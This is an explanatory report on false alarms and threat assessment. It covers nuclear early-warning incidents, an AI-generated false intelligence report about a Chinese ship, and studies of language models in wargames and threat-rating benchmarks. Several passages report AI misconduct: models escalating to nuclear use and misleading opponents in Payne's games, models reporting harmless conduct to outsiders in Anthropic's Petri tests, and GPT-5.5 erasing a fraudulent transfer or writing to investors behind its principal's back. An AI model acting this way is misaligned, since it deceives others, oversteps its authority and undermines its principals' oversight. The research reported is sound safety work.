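Even a 5% chance of war might have justified mobilising. If being caught unprepared was 100 times as harmful as a needless mobilisation, mobilising was justified at any probability above about 1%. Israel's leaders treated "low probability" as a reason to wait, when they should have weighed it against the harm each mistake would do. The same Egyptian source warned on the night of 5 October that war would begin the next day. Israel started to mobilise in the morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. The war killed more than 2,500 Israelis and many more Egyptians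 and Syrians.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, considered attacking in May but postponed the attack. Historians give several reasons for the delay, including diplomacy and Syria's lack of readiness. If Israel's mobilisation also contributed, the May alert was partly a success, though it is usually called a false alarm that made Israel less willing to respond in October. Labelling it a false alarm in an agent's training data could teach the agent to ignore warnings that help prevent attacks.

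### The Chinese ship report of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reported that the claim came from an analyst's chatbot.

The analyst, who worked for US special operations forces, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the boarding, discovered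 the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, wrote that the familiar format seems to have made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Military officials trust such reports because they assume people have weighed the sources. If the finding had reached them as a chatbot's reading of a manifest, they would have had an obvious reason to check it sooner.

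The low base rate was another reason to check. Few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so the finding was probably a false alarm unless the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship.

CNN couldn't learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The Straits Times noted that the report didn't give the ship's destination. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot expressed any doubt that was later left out.

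According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. They also wanted to know about any similar failures that had not become public. One of CNN's sources said this kind of error was not isolated in the intelligence agencies.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

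A false alarm usually becomes a famous near miss because someone held back and was right. If the attack is real, holding back is remembered as an intelligence failure, like the one in 1973. An agent that learned mainly from Petrov's story would conclude that alarms are false and restraint is wise, while one that learned from Pearl Harbor would conclude the opposite. People tell both kinds of story because of how the events turned out, so neither kind shows how often alarms are real.

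Routine cases far outnumber the famous ones. According to a Senate report cited by Podvig, 1,500 to 2,000 signals a year in 1979 and 1980 led US command centres to confer about a possible missile. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. The system also produced two or three purely internal errors a year, which nobody recorded before June 1980. We can therefore learn very little from a chart of famous incidents about how often warning systems fail or how often operators quietly deal with the failure.

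Memories are unreliable too. In the best-known story from 1979, Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. But the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false alarm, about a single missile off the coast of Oregon. Some suspect, based on Odom's notes from the time, that Brzezinski merged the two incidents.

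The fact that no false alarm has caused a nuclear war is only partly reassuring. Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms, each with a 5% chance of causing one. The world would have had about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. A record without an accidental war would be expected if the safeguards were excellent, but it would not be surprising even if they were fairly poor.

The cases are more useful for showing how errors happen than how often. They show that a simulation can reach a live display and that a crew can misread a climbing aircraft. To estimate how often an agent would make such mistakes, its operator needs a sample that includes routine cases and is chosen before anyone knows the outcomes.

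### AI in nuclear early warning

Governments have mostly debated whether AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, took the same position but wanted AI to help commanders process information and decide faster.

AI could help with early warning. Forden and colleagues describe how Russia changed its hardware and software to filter out rare reflections like those of 1983, and built up a large record of natural events that look like missiles. A modern model trained on such a record might recognise a reflection within seconds.

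Podvig doubts that keeping a person in the loop is enough. In 1980, the officers had direct evidence that no attack was under way, but they still gave weight to a display of meaningless numbers. He asks readers to imagine that the display had instead shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. People would still make the final decision, but automation bias could leave them with little independent judgement.

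Even a very accurate model would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare enough. Suppose a model classifies 2,000 signals a year, raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless signal in 100,000, and catches every attack. It would raise one false alarm every 50 years. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, about 95% of its alarms would still be false. It would also be very difficult to test the model's false alarm rate. To be 95% confident that it was no higher than 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 harmless signals without a single false alarm, or 150 years of data.

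The engineers would have no real nuclear missile attacks to train the model on either. They would have to use missile tests and simulations, and the simulations might leave out whatever made a real attack unusual.

The argument became more urgent in 2026. In January, the Pentagon published a strategy for adopting AI faster across the military, including in decision support. In their September letter about the Chinese ship, the three senators criticised that strategy for treating governance as an obstacle and objected to the withdrawal of National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security. A framework issued with the memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because an early-warning system can mislead a president without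 making a decision.

A government could limit the danger by using AI only to look for harmless explanations of alarms, never to raise them. Such a system could have suggested to Petrov that sunlight had caused the alarm, but it might also explain away a real attack. That risk is easier to accept for a country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate later. A country that plans to launch before the missiles land has less time to catch either a false alarm or a wrongly dismissed attack.

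## Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test an AI agent in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries and record what the models do. Most of these studies measure escalation, which means moving to more forceful actions. A model may attack because it overestimated the threat from its opponent, or because it judged the opponent correctly and decided that it would gain by attacking. Better threat assessment would help only in the first case.

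### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with eight countries, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from disarmament to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't say it was a simulation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

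All five models escalated at the start, even when the game began without a conflict, and none clearly de-escalated over the 14 days. They built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. Escalation was often sudden and followed no pattern that the researchers could predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 took about one nuclear action per simulation and GPT-4-Base took about 20. GPT-4-Base once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

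Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base launched nuclear strikes but had a slightly lower average score than GPT-3.5 (19.1 against 20.9), because GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions and the scores of its minor ones added up. The score also doesn't measure whether an action was justified. Some of the countries had instructions to change the world order, so a neighbour that armed itself may have been right to see them as a threat.

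*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models weren't closer to human behaviour.

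The models weren't more aggressive than the experts in every respect. All three were more in favour of holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon help with targeting. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the models' choices. The simulated experts rarely disagreed with one another, even when the prompt told them to argue, so a government that asked one of these models to play a panel of advisers would have got little range of opinion.

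These models are now several generations old. The two studies found problems worth testing for, but their results are weak evidence of how often current models have them.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Payne recorded both what each model did and what it expected its opponent to do.

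On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced its own plans and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. Payne had scored these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war), with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models didn't see the scores.

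Payne calculated the average error of the forecasts by subtracting the predicted action from the actual one. A positive figure means a model underestimated its opponent, and a negative one means the model overestimated it.

| Model | Average error | Average size of error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | 97 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | 85 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | 149 | 8% |

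Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, but its average error was close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. For example, if a model forecasts a nuclear threat (350) when its opponent only moves nuclear weapons forward (175), and then makes the opposite mistake, its average error is zero even though both forecasts were off by 175 points. Gemini usually overestimated aggression, but it also made severe underestimates more often than Claude did.

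The scale's uneven spacing makes some mistakes look bigger than others. A model that expected a diplomatic protest (3) and got all-out conventional war (100) would be wrong by 97 points, while one that confused several nuclear strikes (725) with the next step up, a threat to destroy cities (850), would be wrong by 125 points.

The averages also depend on the opponents. GPT-5.2 often faced Claude, which was good at misleading opponents about how far it would go. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time below 200 points, but went further than announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points. GPT-5.2 was easier for Claude to predict because it usually did what it said in the open-ended games. GPT-5.2's figure of +43 therefore reflects both its optimistic predictions and the opponents it faced.

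### Escalating with an accurate view

Claude made the most accurate forecasts, yet it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. The rules of the game might explain this, though misperception doesn't. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained five points of territory won outright. A model that correctly expected a conventional attack could therefore gain territory by escalating beyond it.

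The rules also gave the models a reason to use nuclear weapons, because a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne calls it "somewhat alarming" that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. But a model that conceded would usually have lost territory, and the game had no civilians to save or economy to protect. These results show that the models could work out how to win a brutal game, but are weaker evidence of what the same models would recommend to a government that mainly wanted to avoid a war.

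### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

The prompts invited the models to tell their opponents about an accident, but none of them did. Gemini once planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it really was. The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias".

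Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. But GPT-5.2 had good reason to suspect that Claude was acting deliberately. If 10% of Claude's actions between 200 and 500 points were accidents, and Claude went further than announced in 70% of its actions in that range, at most one in seven of those escalations was an accident. GPT-5.2 itself went further than announced on only about 10% of its turns, so when it did, an accident was a much more likely explanation. To recognise accidents, an agent needs to know how often its opponent deliberately goes further than announced.

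Admitting an accident might not have worked, because an aggressor could make the same excuse. A model could have made the claim more believable by also de-escalating on the next turn. Payne's models had the information about their own mistakes that a contrite strategy requires, but they still let their opponents assume the moves were deliberate.

Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the games. Both involved GPT-5.2, whose choices of 725 and 950 were raised to 1,000 by accident. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents, and suggests that Claude was just luckier. Payne explains where the two cases came from, but the objection is fair. Claude reached 850 points ten times, and an accident of two steps from there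 would also have meant strategic nuclear war. If each of those ten choices had a 10% chance of an accident, Claude's chance of avoiding one every time was about one in three.

### What restraint cost GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned that they could push forward safely, as the deterrence model predicts. It often recognized that it was losing but kept predicting that its opponents would hold back, and underestimating the threat in this way did serious harm in these games.

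GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900, and its opponents now made the damaging underestimates. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude had based its expectations on how GPT-5.2 behaved when it still had time to wait. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

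Gemini made a similar mistake. It wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might be hiding a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne interprets this as a failure to use its own reasoning. However, a forecast of a single action can't express a probability. If Gemini estimated a 70% chance of a threat and a 30% chance of a strike, a threat was the right forecast, but Gemini still needed to prepare for a strike.

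In one scenario that came close to testing false alarms, models were told that the opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike and might launch within hours. In one game, Gemini accepted the warning and chose strategic nuclear war on turn 4. In another, Claude pointed out that its intelligence had "significant gaps", began by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. But the models were also told that the side that hesitated would face annihilation, so Gemini may have been following the instructions as much as misjudging its opponent.

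GPT-5.2's reversal is unlikely to be luck. If deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins would fall among its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different stories, some of them much more alarming. In one, the models read that defeat would destroy their country's political system and that they had to consider "all options". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. A test that changed only the deadline would isolate its effect.

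### Attacking before there is any evidence

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version against copies of themselves.

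| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown number of periods | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Most of these attacks came in the first period, before the opponent had acted, so they can't have come from misreading its behaviour. The agents had only the payoffs and their own assumptions about what the other side would do. When they knew the game had ten periods, many reasoned backwards from the end. Neither side has a reason to keep the peace in the last period, so neither has a reason to keep it in the one before, and so on back to the first. This is standard game theory, and an agent can follow it without thinking its opponent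 is unusually hostile.

Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the one with messages, but all of its games ended in war when it knew the number of periods. GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on the game having no known end.

Part of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each model had attacked as often as in the basic version, and the agents had decided independently, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. In fact, 81% did, and most of the remaining difference came from Sonnet.

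Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced war by helping agents reassure each other. Reassurance may explain how some pairs kept the peace later, but it can't explain most of the fall in wars. Agents sent their first message along with their first action, so neither side had read a message when it chose whether to attack. The number of wars in the first period still fell from 51 to 33. The models must have been responding to the prospect of talking, or to the way the prompt described it.

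### Different answers to the same question

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used separate questions instead of games. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Versions of the scenarios differed in which country the model was advising, and some included extra sentences. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. For each crisis, a model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

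The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in fewer than 2% of its answers.

This seems to contradict Payne's results. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported nuclear threats in 95% of his games. Some of the gap arises because that figure counts games instead of decisions. If two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, about 48% of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from differences between the tests, since Jensen and colleagues did not reward escalation with territory or victory.

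The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Although Gemini was the most consistent model, it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added sentences did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The sentences had no significant effect on the other five models. Countries have different nuclear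 policies, and some models mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so the difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias. The benchmark doesn't define correct answers or include human answers for comparison, so it can't show which recommendations were too aggressive.

Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent found some models recommending a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This is a problem for the whole field, because a model that treats a crisis as fiction may be bolder than it would be in a real one. Rivera and colleagues told models that their actions had real consequences,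 but this may not stop models from treating the crisis as fiction if the countries have invented names such as Red and Purple.

### Making the models less aggressive

Small changes to a prompt may make models less aggressive as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' wargame using Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They lowered the model's temperature or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

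| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

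Ten runs per setting with one small model are far from enough to support that conclusion. The two changes also work differently. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answers, which removes rare and violent choices. If a model's most likely answer were to attack, a low temperature would make it attack more reliably. The instruction to think about de-escalation makes restraint more likely whatever the other side is doing.

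Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. A country that disarmed every day while its neighbours invaded would get the best possible escalation score, but GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games suggest that it might lose. In signal detection terms, the instruction may have raised the model's threshold without improving its sensitivity. To find out, researchers would need games in which some opponents plan to attack and others only want to be safe. They could then count how often a model attacks a peaceful opponent and how often it fails to prepare for a hostile one.

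## Testing whether models overstate threats

Most of the wargames measured how forcefully models act. That is separate from whether models overestimate threats, a question political scientists have long asked about governments.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, examined how the US government made its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Threat assessments usually involve some doubt, so an official who leans towards the worse possibility may only be careful. Kaufmann separates this ordinary caution from threat inflation, which has at least one of four marks:

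- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- They apply a double standard to intelligence, which favours the worst case.
- They are circular. The US government treated Saddam Hussein's supposed hostility as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility.

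Jane Kellett Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted by the Cato Institute, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The word "attempt" implies intent, but a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticises the term for often lumping deliberate exaggeration together with honest misjudgement. Researchers can test whether a language model overstates threats by comparing its answers with a disinterested analysis, without settling whether the model has intentions.

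### From a definition to a measurement

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the model's stated probability minus a reference probability, averaged over many cases. If a model estimates 30% where the reference is 10%, its error for that case is +20 points. The reference could be the known odds in a simulated case, the frequency of attacks among similar past cases, or the estimates of several independent experts. If the experts' estimates range from 5% to 25%, an answer of 60% is inflated under Kaufmann's standard, but an answer of 20% isn't.

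Many studies instead count false alarms and misses, which is less informative than it sounds. False alarms minus misses always equals total alarms minus real threats, so having more false alarms than misses means only that the model raised more alarms than there were threats. A well-calibrated agent will do that on purpose if misses are much more harmful than false alarms, as the earlier agent did when it raised 1,570 false alarms and missed 56 attacks.

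A model that distinguishes poorly between threat levels can also appear to overstate threats. Suppose 68% of events are low-level threats, 22% medium and 10% high, and a program picks one of the three labels at random. It will rate 53% of events too high and only 14% too low, because most events are low-level and can't be underrated.

Researchers could also test for Kaufmann's other marks. To look for a double standard, they could give a model reports from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the probability of an attack starts at 20%, an alarming report should raise it to 50% and a reassuring one should lower it to about 6%. A model that raises its estimate to 50% but lowers it only to 15% is giving more weight to alarming reports. To look for circular reasoning, researchers could ask the model to estimate a rival's weapons, then its intentions, then its weapons again. The second weapons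 estimate shouldn't be higher than the first, since the model has received no new information in between. If a model errs upwards on all ten of ten unrelated questions, chance is a poor explanation, because an unbiased model would do so only about once in a thousand tries.

### Rating the severity of threat reports

The most direct test so far is in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025). Organisations use the MISP platform to share reports of malicious software, stolen data and other security events, and analysts can give each report a threat level. The researchers collected 2,005 public reports in August 2025 and removed those that had no level or were too long, leaving 1,622. Analysts had rated 68% of these low, 22% medium and 10% high.

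The researchers set aside 486 reports for testing and asked ten open-weight models to choose a level for each. The prompt defined the levels; for example, "high" meant a confirmed or highly credible threat that was likely to do severe harm, and "low" meant weak signs or common malware with limited effects.

The best untuned model was right 31.7% of the time, while answering "low" every time would have been right 68.3% of the time. The table shows the results for the five models that the researchers also fine-tuned, or trained further on examples from the same collection. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three levels equal weight, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rare levels.

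| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 68.3% | | 0.27 | |
| Command-R+ (111 billion parameters) | 31.7% | 69.8% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 31.5% | 67.5% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 26.5% | 70.4% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 20.8% | 66.9% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 9.5% | 50.4% | 0.06 | 0.41 |

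Wang and colleagues report that the untuned models often answered "high" or "medium" for low-level events, and the accuracy figures confirm this. Command-R+ gave 332 wrong answers, but only 154 of the test reports were medium or high. At least 178 of its errors were therefore on low-level reports, which a model can only rate too high. Several models were also much less accurate than random guessing, which would have scored about 33%, so low sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

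Some of the errors had nothing to do with threats, though. When the researchers gave the models the reports as raw data files instead of plain text, the score of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) fell from 20.8% to 4.5%. The researchers think part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format.

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the mixture of examples mattered. When the researchers trained the models on all 1,136 remaining reports, of which 774 were low, the models answered "low" in more than 90% of test cases, regardless of the report's contents. Their accuracy looked good, but they missed most of the serious threats. The results in the table come from training on a balanced set with 111 reports at each level. The models' answers then came closer to the real proportions, although a balanced set in principle teaches a model that high-level threats are as common as low-level ones, which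 inflates their odds about sevenfold. The best model got only ten more reports right than always answering "low" would have, but it was far better at identifying the serious threats.

The labels are also judgements, made by analysts at different organisations who hadn't read the researchers' prompt and may not have agreed on what "high" means. A report naming a well-known group of government hackers fits the prompt's definition of a high-level threat, but an analyst might rate it low because the attack was old or had failed. The study therefore measured the models' bias relative to these analysts, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching the models the analysts' habits. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models err towards caution, but they didn't test this. All ten models are more than a year old, and none was a leading commercial model.

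### Deciding which software flaws are urgent

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, found the same tendency with a different kind of threat. They gave four models descriptions of 384 real software vulnerabilities and asked whether attackers were exploiting each one, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much harm it could do to the organisation and to people. A standard decision tree turned the answers into one of four recommendations, ranging from "track" (monitor the flaw) to "act" (fix it immediately).

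The researchers tried twelve styles of prompt and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and ran everything three times, which made 165,888 queries. The reference answers to the first three questions came from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The agency can't know how much a flaw matters to a particular organisation, so the researchers answered the fourth question themselves.

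All four models recommended too much urgency more often than too little. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent, which leaves at most 7,400 that were not urgent enough. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 were each too urgent more often than they were correct.

Exact agreement with the reference was barely better than chance, at 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reference recommendation was usually "track", the lowest level, so a model that understood very little would also have overstated more often than it understated. For the power plant, however, the three weaker models recommended "attend" or "act" far more often than the reference did, sometimes in more than half of all cases. The study recorded no probabilities, so it can't show whether these models overestimated the danger or applied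 a low threshold for urgency.

### Judging a whistleblower's motives

People can also be too quick to see hostility, a tendency psychologists call hostile attribution bias. A driver with this bias who is cut off in traffic tends to assume that the other driver meant it. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) describe links between the bias and aggression, anxiety and paranoia in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*.

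When language models judge people's motives, they seem to have the opposite bias. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. In earlier studies, 867 people had rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how far Dr Bauer was acting out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone. Wu and Shi asked models to answer the same questions in the roles of 200 simulated people for each version of the story.

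When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, rated him as less malicious than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points depending on the model and where he reported it. They also rated him as less self-interested, by 0.10 to 1.46 points, and more concerned for others, by 0.59 to 1.59. Five models from other developers had shown the same pattern in the researchers' earlier work. But when he kept quiet, Google's Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) rated him lower on duty and concern than people did, so the models' ratings weren't more favourable in every case.

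The gap was wider when nobody suggested any motives. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people wrote that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in 0% to 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the employee had a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was 0% to 7%.

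The model may internally represent a person's motive as malicious but have learned to leave this out of its answers. To test this, the researchers trained probes on short texts that stated a person's motive outright, then used them to read Gemma's internal signals just before it gave a rating. They put the signal and the rating on a common scale, where 1 matched texts that stated the motive and 0 matched texts that stated its opposite.

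| Motive, when Dr Bauer told the compliance office | Internal signal | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two bad motives, Gemma's ratings were statistically indistinguishable from its internal signal. The ratings were apparently low because the signal itself was weak, not because Gemma suppressed a strong one. For the two good motives, its ratings were well above the internal signal. Wu and Shi could raise the malice ratings to the human level by strengthening the internal signal for malice, but this also raised the ratings for self-interest and concern for others.

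If that holds for other models, telling an agent to be more frank about its suspicions won't help it notice a malicious insider, because it first has to find the insider's grudge. But the internal measurements come from one small model, and a probe detects only the kind of signal its makers trained it to find.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody knows his real motives. The people in the study may have been too cynical about him, and the models closer to the truth. The result shows that the models differ from people, and it is evidence against the idea that language models are suspicious of everything.

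### Reporting conduct that does no harm

An agent that overstates a threat may also report someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2025, while testing a tool called Petri, Anthropic saw some models try to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Petri uses one AI agent to play the users and software around the tested model, and another model to score the result. The tested models worked as agents inside fictional organisations, on routine tasks such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing.

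Some models also tried to report conduct that the test described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. In such stories, a company that secretly dumps something in the sea is usually the villain.

Anthropic then changed one part of the scenario at a time for seven models. Removing the instruction to act independently reduced reporting the most, or nearly the most, for every model. Removing the wrongdoing had a smaller and less consistent effect. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest reporting score in the original scenario, at about 0.8 out of 1. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, which fell to under 0.05 without the instruction. Reporting therefore depended heavily on how much freedom the models were given, which affects their threshold for reporting, and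 too little on whether anyone was doing harm.

Nobody asked the models how likely they thought the conduct was to be harmful, so it is unclear whether they believed the clean water was dangerous or knew it was safe and reported it anyway. Anthropic gives no rate for false reports, and all these models are now old.

Newer models still act without permission when the wrongdoing is real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated company founder who has moved $35,000 to his own account and wants to send investors a misleading notice. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him and removed the transfer from the records. In another, it discovered the fraud and wrote to the investors without telling him. These tests can reveal missed wrongdoing and unauthorised reports, but they can't measure false alarms because the founder is guilty every time.

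### Why the direction of error depends on the task

Models overrated threat reports and software flaws, but they underrated a whistleblower's malice. Studies of security alerts also found many missed threats. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for having GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. The best method still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, though its published scores imply only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts.

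The model often treated a failure to find evidence as evidence of safety, even if it had searched in the wrong place. With ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each search after seeing the last result, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of a large technology company. A language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it received, but also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated security risks lower than human respondents did, although the models' ratings tended to rise and fall with theirs.

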